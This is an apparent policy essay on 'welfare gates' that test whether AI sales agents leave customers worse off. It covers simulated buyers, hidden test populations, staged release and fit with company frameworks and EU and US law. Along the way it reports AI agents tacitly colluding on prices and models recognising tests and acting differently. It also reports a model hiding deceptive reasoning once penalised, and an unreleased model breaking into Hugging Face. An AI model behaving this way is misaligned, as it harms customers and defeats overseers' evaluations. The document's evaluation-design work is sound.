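Pricing is a more realistic example. Chen, Hansen and Lu, in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, describe a simulation in which two AI agents repeatedly set prices and observed the resulting sales and profits. When instructed not to undermine profits, agents running on GPT-4o gradually raised their prices, without communicating, to the level a monopolist would charge and sometimes above it. A test with one agent and a competitor whose prices never change couldn't reveal this.

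Similar problems arise when agents work together. *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents* (2026) compared teams of AI agents with single agents that used the same model, on 12 tasks where business goals conflicted with safety guidelines. The teams achieved more of the business goals but followed the guidelines less. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) points out that a group of agents can amplify a false belief even if no agent in it would spread misinformation on its own.

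*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) therefore recommends testing the whole system over many rounds, because some failures take time to develop. But testing every combination of agents quickly requires a large number of runs. Ten agents, each either present or absent, make 1,024 possible markets. At 300 runs each, as in the earlier example with interacting buyers, the evaluator would need more than 300,000 runs. It seems more practical to test the current market with and without the new agent, and then a market in which every seller uses it.

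### Defences

The most obvious defence against tuning is to keep the test population secret. Researchers already do something similar when they train agents. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) uses different AI judges for training and testing, and *MIMESIS* (2026) tests agents on users simulated by nine models not used in training.

A hidden population helps less if it shares the public one's quirks, which is likely if similar language models simulate both. In the example with 100 versions, about 18 cents of the apparent gain came from quirks. If the hidden buyers' quirks have a correlation of 0.5 with the public buyers' quirks, about 9 cents of that false gain remain in the hidden test. The developer also learns something about the hidden buyers from every verdict, so the evaluator has to replace them from time to time and rerun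 the baseline on the new ones.

Chen and colleagues suggest varying the payoffs, wording and roles in each test, so that a developer can't teach an agent the right answers to a few well-known games. They add that playing "fairly" whatever the payoffs is a sign of such teaching. That sign wouldn't help in the seller game, because a truly honest seller also gives the same advice at every price. Varied tests may also share a recognisable style. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) warns that a test that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

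Secrecy also requires someone other than the developer to run the test, though even a fully independent evaluator can't stop an agent from recognising it. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards. One of them, Transluce, is spending six weeks examining how well OpenAI's tests capture deception, manipulation and other behaviour (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*). The terms limit what assessors can publish. Apollo Research, another of the four, can't use information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI can also request the removal of confidential evidence, though not just because a finding is unfavourable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of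 an earlier promise to give evaluators the same access as employees.

Chen and colleagues would treat test detection as emissions law treats defeat devices, the mechanisms that make a car run cleaner in a test than on the road. A developer whose agent detected the test would have circumvented the rule, even if the agent passed. This should deter developers from building in test detection, but a language model can learn to recognise tests without being designed to. OpenAI and Apollo found that models reasoned more about tests and grading over the course of ordinary training to make them more capable. A ban that required proof of intent would not cover this learned recognition, and a ban on any recognition would probably rule out most leading models.

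Penalising a model for mentioning the test could make things worse. Kovařík and colleagues describe how OpenAI penalised a model for showing deceptive reasoning, and the model learned to hide the reasoning without changing its behaviour. It would make more sense to penalise a difference in behaviour between the test and real use, whatever caused it.

Finding such a difference requires comparing test results with what happens after release. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that OpenAI staff used before any wider release. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new tests from the failures.

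A developer could do the same with a sales agent by randomly assigning a small group of customers to the new agent and another group to the baseline. If individual results have a standard deviation of $4 and the tolerance is 50 cents, a harmless agent would have an 80% chance of passing with about 800 customers in each group. The agent that cost real buyers 72 cents would have less than a 1% chance. Its 800 test customers would lose about $580 in total, compared with the $7.2 million that buyers would lose if it handled 10 million purchases.

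This works for frequent, small losses that show up soon after a purchase. It would be poor at detecting whether an agent ruins one customer in 10,000, or gives pension advice that turns out badly in 20 years. The comparison also has to continue after the first results. Kovařík and colleagues mention HP printers that accepted other companies' ink cartridges during testing but began to reject them after a firmware update that HP had programmed to take effect only months later.

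## Where a gate could fit in company frameworks and law

Companies that make the most capable AI models already have written rules for holding a model back, some of which address manipulation. These rules, and the laws behind them, deal with what a model can do, which techniques it uses or how bad the worst outcome could be. None of them limits the average loss to the people an agent talks to, so a welfare gate would add to all of them.

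### Google DeepMind's manipulation level

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm if Google took no precautions. The one for manipulation is "Harmful manipulation level 1 (exploratory)". A model reaches it if its manipulative abilities let it "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" when it talks to people, "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. "Exploratory" means Google considers the research young and may change the level substantially.

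Reaching the level doesn't automatically block a release. The process is:

1. Google sets an alert threshold to warn it that a model may soon reach the level. When a model crosses the threshold, Google assesses how close it is and draws up a response plan.
2. If the model reaches the level, Google recommends "Security level 2+" for its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. This is meant to stop insiders and well-resourced criminals from stealing them.
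3. Google adds safeguards, such as extra training, monitoring and user verification, and tests whether people can get around them.
4. Google writes a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.
5. A governance body inside the company decides whether to accept that risk. Only then can outsiders use the model.
6. Google monitors the model after release and may revise the safety case.

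A welfare gate could supply evidence for the safety case, but Google's standard is more lenient than the gates described so far. Its baseline is equivalent to having no agent, and by that measure even a thoroughly dishonest seller in the seller game does no harm to a rational buyer. The standard also covers only severe harm, which probably excludes a sales agent that costs 10 million buyers 50 cents each, or $5 million in total.

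Google may also consider whether competitors' models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add little risk. Comparing a release with competitors' models has the same weakness as comparing it with the company's previous release. If every company's agents become slightly more manipulative, none of them looks worse than the rest.

A better place for a gate may be the "tracked capability levels" that Google added in April 2026 for harm that is significant but not severe. Google has set these levels for biological and other weapons and for models that might escape human control, but not yet for manipulation, though it says it may add more.

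### OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI once had a rule that could have blocked a model for being too persuasive. It adopted its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, according to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, an entry in AGORA's database of AI policies. Persuasion was one of four tracked risks, each rated from low to critical. The critical level came close to a welfare standard because it described a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. OpenAI had said it wouldn't release any model that posed more than a medium risk, according to Fortune (2025).

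The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) no longer lists persuasion as a tracked risk. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion doesn't meet these criteria, but didn't specify which ones it fails. It also concluded that many of the problems persuasion poses need solutions from society as a whole. The company now deals with persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, a ban on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

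Ordinary commercial persuasion clearly falls short of the severity test in OpenAI's framework. If buyers lost 50 cents on each purchase, it would take 200 billion purchases for losses to reach $100 billion. A welfare gate therefore mostly targets harms that the framework deliberately leaves out.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) still listed harmful persuasion among the risk areas in OpenAI's framework in August 2026, 16 months after OpenAI removed it.

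OpenAI is rewriting its framework again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI announced the rewrite on 18 August, after finding that its Astra model might have reached the critical level for cyberattacks. During testing, another unreleased model had also broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version. Its *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, still applies the existing framework and links to the April 2025 update. The *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026), from 17 November, assesses the same three categories as before: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Since both reasons for the rewrite concern cyberattacks, there is little sign that persuasion will return to the framework.

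Manipulation has come back, though, in a second framework that OpenAI (2026) introduced in May 2026 to explain how it complies with new laws in California and the EU. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers four "systemic" risks. Cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control each have three tiers of increasing danger, but harmful manipulation has none. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may address these risks better than testing models beforehand.

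This argument is convincing for influence operations, where the harm depends on who uses the model and how many fake accounts they run. It is less convincing for a sales agent or a companion chatbot, because much of the harm comes from the conversation itself, which a developer can simulate before release.

Anthropic also left persuasion out of the October 2024 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but said the capability wasn't yet understood well enough for it to make commitments.

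### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice offers makers of the most advanced general-purpose models a voluntary way to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Companies that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* must write a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. They must also assess four specified risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting.

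Commitment 4 of the chapter covers the decision itself. The table compares its requirements with what a welfare gate could provide.

| Requirement | What a gate could supply | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable risk tiers based on the model's capabilities, including one it hasn't reached | A measured welfare loss that can separate one tier from the next | Evidence of what the model could do under other instructions |
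| An explanation of how the tiers determine whether each risk, and the overall risk, is acceptable | A pass/fail rule for losses to the agent's users | Harm to elections and to people outside the simulation, and the other three risks |
| A justification of this method | Reasons for the tolerance and the baseline | Evidence that simulated people respond like real ones |
| A safety margin | A confidence limit and an allowance for the simulator gap | An allowance for later gains in capability and for safeguards that fail |
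| A decision to proceed only if the risk is acceptable, and otherwise to restrict or withdraw the model, reduce the risk and reassess it | A block on release | Rules for development, internal use and models already on the market |

The tiers are the main obstacle. For the four specified risks, a company must define its tiers by capability and can't replace them with another criterion, although it may add risk estimates and other measures. A welfare gate tests one agent with one set of instructions, so it can't serve as a tier on its own.

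A developer could also use the same simulation to measure a model's capability by searching for the instructions that do the most damage. Suppose a model costs simulated buyers 30 cents each when it follows a shop's sales instructions, but $4 each when told to exploit every weakness it finds. The gate for the shop's agent would use the 30-cent loss, while the model's capability tier would depend on the $4 loss. The boundary between two tiers could be, for example, a loss of $1 per buyer under the worst of 50 sets of instructions.

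This would also suit the way companies build AI products, since a model's maker could measure the worst case and a shop that builds a sales agent on that model could run the gate. But the code wouldn't require the shop to run it. The code applies only to the companies that make the models, and its drafters assumed there would be only about 5 to 15 of them.

OpenAI's lack of tiers for manipulation looks like a gap. The company describes its published governance framework as a summary of the framework it keeps for the EU code, so the full version may include such tiers. If it doesn't, a worst-case welfare loss could help define them.

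For other risks, OpenAI already uses the same burden of proof as a non-inferiority test. As part of its safety margin, it has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI tightened security in August because it couldn't rule out that Astra had reached the critical level for cyberattacks, and confirmed three weeks later that the model had.

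The code's timetable is a weakness because a company need not confirm its framework until two weeks before it puts a model on the market, which may be after it has run the tests. It could therefore look at the results and then write a tolerance that the model meets.

The code also distinguishes light automated tests, which companies run throughout a model's life, from a full assessment before release. Simulated buyers are well suited to the light tests, and trials with real people to the full assessment.

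### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

The AI Act also bans some manipulation outright, and its bans apply to the shop as well as the model's maker. Article 5 prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour, or are meant to, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead people to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation, again where significant harm is likely.

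The bans have applied since February 2025, and a company that breaks them can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Under non-binding guidelines the Commission published that month, significant harm can be physical, psychological, financial or economic, and lawful persuasion is still allowed.

An agent could pass a welfare gate and still violate Article 5, because a deceptive technique may significantly harm a few people even if average welfare rises, and under Article 5 other people's gains don't cancel that harm. An agent could also fail the gate without breaking the law. Honest but mistaken advice can lower welfare without manipulating anyone, and a 60-cent loss on a purchase is unlikely to count as significant harm.

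The simulation could still be useful for compliance. An evaluator could pick out the simulated people who lost the most, read their conversations and check whether the agent had deceived or pressured them. This would work particularly well for the ban on exploiting vulnerable people, because the evaluator can simulate as many vulnerable people as the test needs. The results may also create a legal risk for the developer, because a company that released an agent after seeing it ruin simulated pensioners would find it hard to argue that similar harm to real people was not reasonably likely.

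### US state laws

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. According to OpenAI, the risks include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. Millions of small losses across separate purchases wouldn't fit this definition, and the law sets no limit on how much an agent may cost its users. But if a company put a welfare gate in its framework, the law might require the company to follow it.

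Other state laws deal with narrower kinds of influence. California forbids using a bot to sell something or influence a vote while deliberately misleading people about whether it is human. It also requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Texas prohibits developing or deploying AI systems intended to encourage people to harm themselves or others or to commit crimes. General consumer law bans deceptive selling, with or without AI. None of these laws requires a company to measure whether its customers end up better or worse off.

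### Certification through economic games

Chen and colleagues propose a form of certification that is closer to a welfare gate. They would treat a language model as an economic agent whose preferences an evaluator can estimate from how it plays games for money. The games come from decades of experiments with people, so the evaluator can compare the model's behaviour with human behaviour.

In their own experiment, they had GPT-4o play games of trust, cooperation and bargaining. They estimated its aversion to being better off than the other player at 0.67, compared with 0.24 for people, but its choices hardly changed when the payoffs did. They call such models "nice but naïve". They then trained one version to consider only its own payoff and another to also consider what would happen if everybody acted as it did, using a few hundred examples for each. In a simulated market, the first version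 settled on monopoly prices, while the second resisted stable collusion. The second version's score for refusing attempts to get around its safety rules also rose from 0.22 to 0.84, but it made things up as often as before.

The proposed certificate would work as follows:

1. An accredited evaluator gets access to the system through its programming interface. The developer doesn't have to publish its code, training data or weights.
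2. The evaluator defines a "deployment envelope": the version of the model, its instructions, its tools, the field it works in and the decisions it is allowed to make.
3. The evaluator estimates the system's preferences in games, then checks whether they predict its behaviour in new games and simulated institutions within the envelope.
4. If the system meets a recognised standard, the evaluator certifies it.
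5. The certificate expires, or the evaluator repeats the tests, when the model, instructions, tools or field changes.

A gate would resemble a bank stress test, in which a regulator checks whether a bank would survive a bad scenario without having to know what every manager thinks. For an AI financial adviser, the scenario could be a trust game in which a customer hands over money and the evaluator checks whether the agent still returns a fair share as the reward for keeping it increases.

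A welfare gate could use the same envelope, evaluators and expiry rules, but it would measure what happens to the people the agent deals with, whereas Chen and colleagues' tests focus on the agent's preferences. The two can differ, since a well-meaning adviser that can't tell good funds from bad ones will still cost its clients money. But a tested preference may be a better guide to new situations than a welfare result from one simulated shop, provided the preference carries over. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that much of the work of showing that it does is still to be done.

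Companies would need a reason to take part. In the lighter version of the proposal, a developer would get a "safe harbour" if it passed validated tests, documented its simulations and disclosed information about the system that scored the model's answers in training. If the agent later harmed someone, a court would presume that the developer hadn't been negligent, but the injured person could present evidence that it had.

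For a welfare gate, the presumption should be easy to rebut, because a pass in simulation is weak evidence about real people and legal protection gives developers another reason to tune their agents to the test. For instance, it should give way when sales records show that real customers lost more than the tolerance.

The stronger version requires insurance for high-impact systems, so that insurers have their own reason to demand good tests. This would probably work better for large losses per person than for small ones. If an agent ruins 20 pensioners who each had $250,000, they will sue and the insurer may have to pay $5 million. If it costs 10 million shoppers 50 cents each, the total is the same, but hardly anyone will make a claim. Insurance would therefore help with the rare disasters that an average can miss, but a gate would still be needed for small, widespread losses.

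### Veto, review trigger or evidence

A company or regulator also has to decide how much power the gate has. It could block a release automatically, trigger a review, or provide one piece of evidence in a safety case.

The case for a veto is that the people who otherwise have the final say also answer for their company's revenue. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, a group of senior staff recommends what to do, but the company's leadership can reject the recommendation. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic of the 2025 version complains that it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice" for the safeguards. A gate avoids this problem by using a fixed tolerance and confidence level.

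Reviewers also have to be very accurate to do better than a veto. Suppose that 100 agents fail the gate, 70 of them harmful and 30 acceptable. As in the earlier example, releasing a harmful agent costs $9 million and blocking an acceptable one costs $1 million. A veto blocks all 100, at a cost of $30 million. If reviewers correctly release 24 of the 30 acceptable agents, that cost falls to $6 million. But each harmful agent they release adds $9 million, so the review costs less than the veto if they release two harmful agents ($24 million) and more if they release three ($33 million).

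Whether review does better than a veto depends on how often the gate is wrong. If 70 of the 100 failed agents were acceptable and reviewers released 56 of them, the reviewers could also release six harmful agents and still do better than the veto. The main argument for review is that results from simulated buyers can be badly wrong in either direction, and a person who reads the transcripts may see that the loss came from a quirk of the simulation.

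OpenAI already uses a similar procedure for other risks. When a model crosses an "indicative threshold" in OpenAI's automated tests, the company can order a "deep dive" with outside experts, red teams or laboratory studies. Failing a welfare gate could similarly lead to a trial with real customers.

Treating the gate as evidence in a safety case has the advantage that no single test has to do everything. A case for the sales agent might make these claims, each with its own support:

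- Average buyers lose no more than 50 cents compared with honest advice. (The welfare gate supports this.)
- No vulnerable group loses more than that. (Separate tests for each group support it.)
- The simulated buyers respond like real ones. (This requires data from people.)
- The agent behaves the same way outside the test. (Only records from real use can show this.)
- Nobody can change the instructions after approval. (This depends on technical controls.)

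Setting the argument out like this makes it obvious how little a pass proves by itself. However, a safety case gives its author more room to explain away a bad result. Google concedes that its assessments often involve some subjective analysis, and it aims to balance safety with innovation. The method is also new to AI. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI calls safety cases for its training runs "an aspirational north star" and doubts that they can soon be as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

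These roles can be combined, because a pass and a failure don't deserve the same weight. Developers should probably let a failure stop the release automatically and count a pass as only one item in the safety case. They could appeal a failure only with new evidence, such as a trial with real customers. This keeps most of the force of a veto but leaves a way to correct the gate's mistakes.

No arrangement helps much if the company can rewrite it, and a company can drop a veto it imposes on itself whenever it wants. OpenAI dropped its limit of medium risk in 2025. In 2026 it announced its latest rewrite days after warning that Astra might be at the critical level, though it also paused training for about two weeks and made its monitoring stricter.

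### Running the gate in practice

Someone outside the company should therefore set the tolerance. Under the EU code, each developer writes and justifies its own criteria, even though it earns the revenue and its customers bear the losses. Chen and colleagues suggest that regulators set up a safety board to choose different tests for different fields, such as comparing pricing agents' prices with competitive prices. The same board could set one tolerance for retail and another for pensions, so that competitors face the same limit. Developers could propose a figure and supply data, but the board would have to publish its decision before any test began.

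An independent evaluator should run the test, on simulated buyers that the developer hasn't seen. The evaluator only needs to use the agent as customers would, with its full instructions and tools, and to confirm that the shop later releases the same version. This is much less access than the four organisations now assessing OpenAI have. They can receive unfinished versions of models, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If developers choose and pay their evaluators, the evaluators have a reason to be lenient, so it would be better for the board to assign them and collect the fee.

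The response to a failure should depend on why the agent failed. If the test was too small to rule out an unacceptable loss, the developer can pay for a larger one, which counts as another attempt. If the test shows a loss above the tolerance, the developer has to change the agent or restrict it. For example, an agent that does harm only when it sells extended warranties could be released if it is barred from selling them. In either case, the previous version stays in use, and the evaluator reports the failure to the board so that the developer can't quietly take the agent to another evaluator.

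After release, the shop should keep a small, randomly chosen group of customers on the baseline. If the shop has 10 million customers and 1% stay on the baseline, the standard error of the real welfare difference is only about 1.3 cents, assuming the same $4 standard deviation as before. This is precise enough to detect an average loss that the simulation missed, at least where the shop can measure what a purchase was worth to the customer, for example from returns and follow-up surveys.

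Evaluators can also use the results to correct the next test. Suppose they allowed for a simulator gap of 20 cents, as in the earlier example, and the agent lost 10 cents per buyer in the simulation but costs real buyers 35 cents. The real loss is still within the 50-cent tolerance, but the gap was 25 cents, not 20, so the next agent should have to rule out a simulated loss of 25 cents instead of 30. Each release thus lets evaluators measure the gap without a separate and expensive human trial.

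Approval also has to expire. OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the risk reports on its most capable models, and updates them sooner if a model changes materially or causes a serious incident. That schedule is too slow for a sales agent whose instructions change every week. Chen and colleagues' rule of re-testing after any change to the instructions fits better, since simulated tests are quick. Re-testing also makes sense when competitors release new agents, because a new agent can change the market even for people who never use it.

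If the real loss rises above the tolerance, the shop should withdraw the agent without waiting for a review. The baseline already serves 1% of customers, so the shop can switch everyone else back to it the same day.
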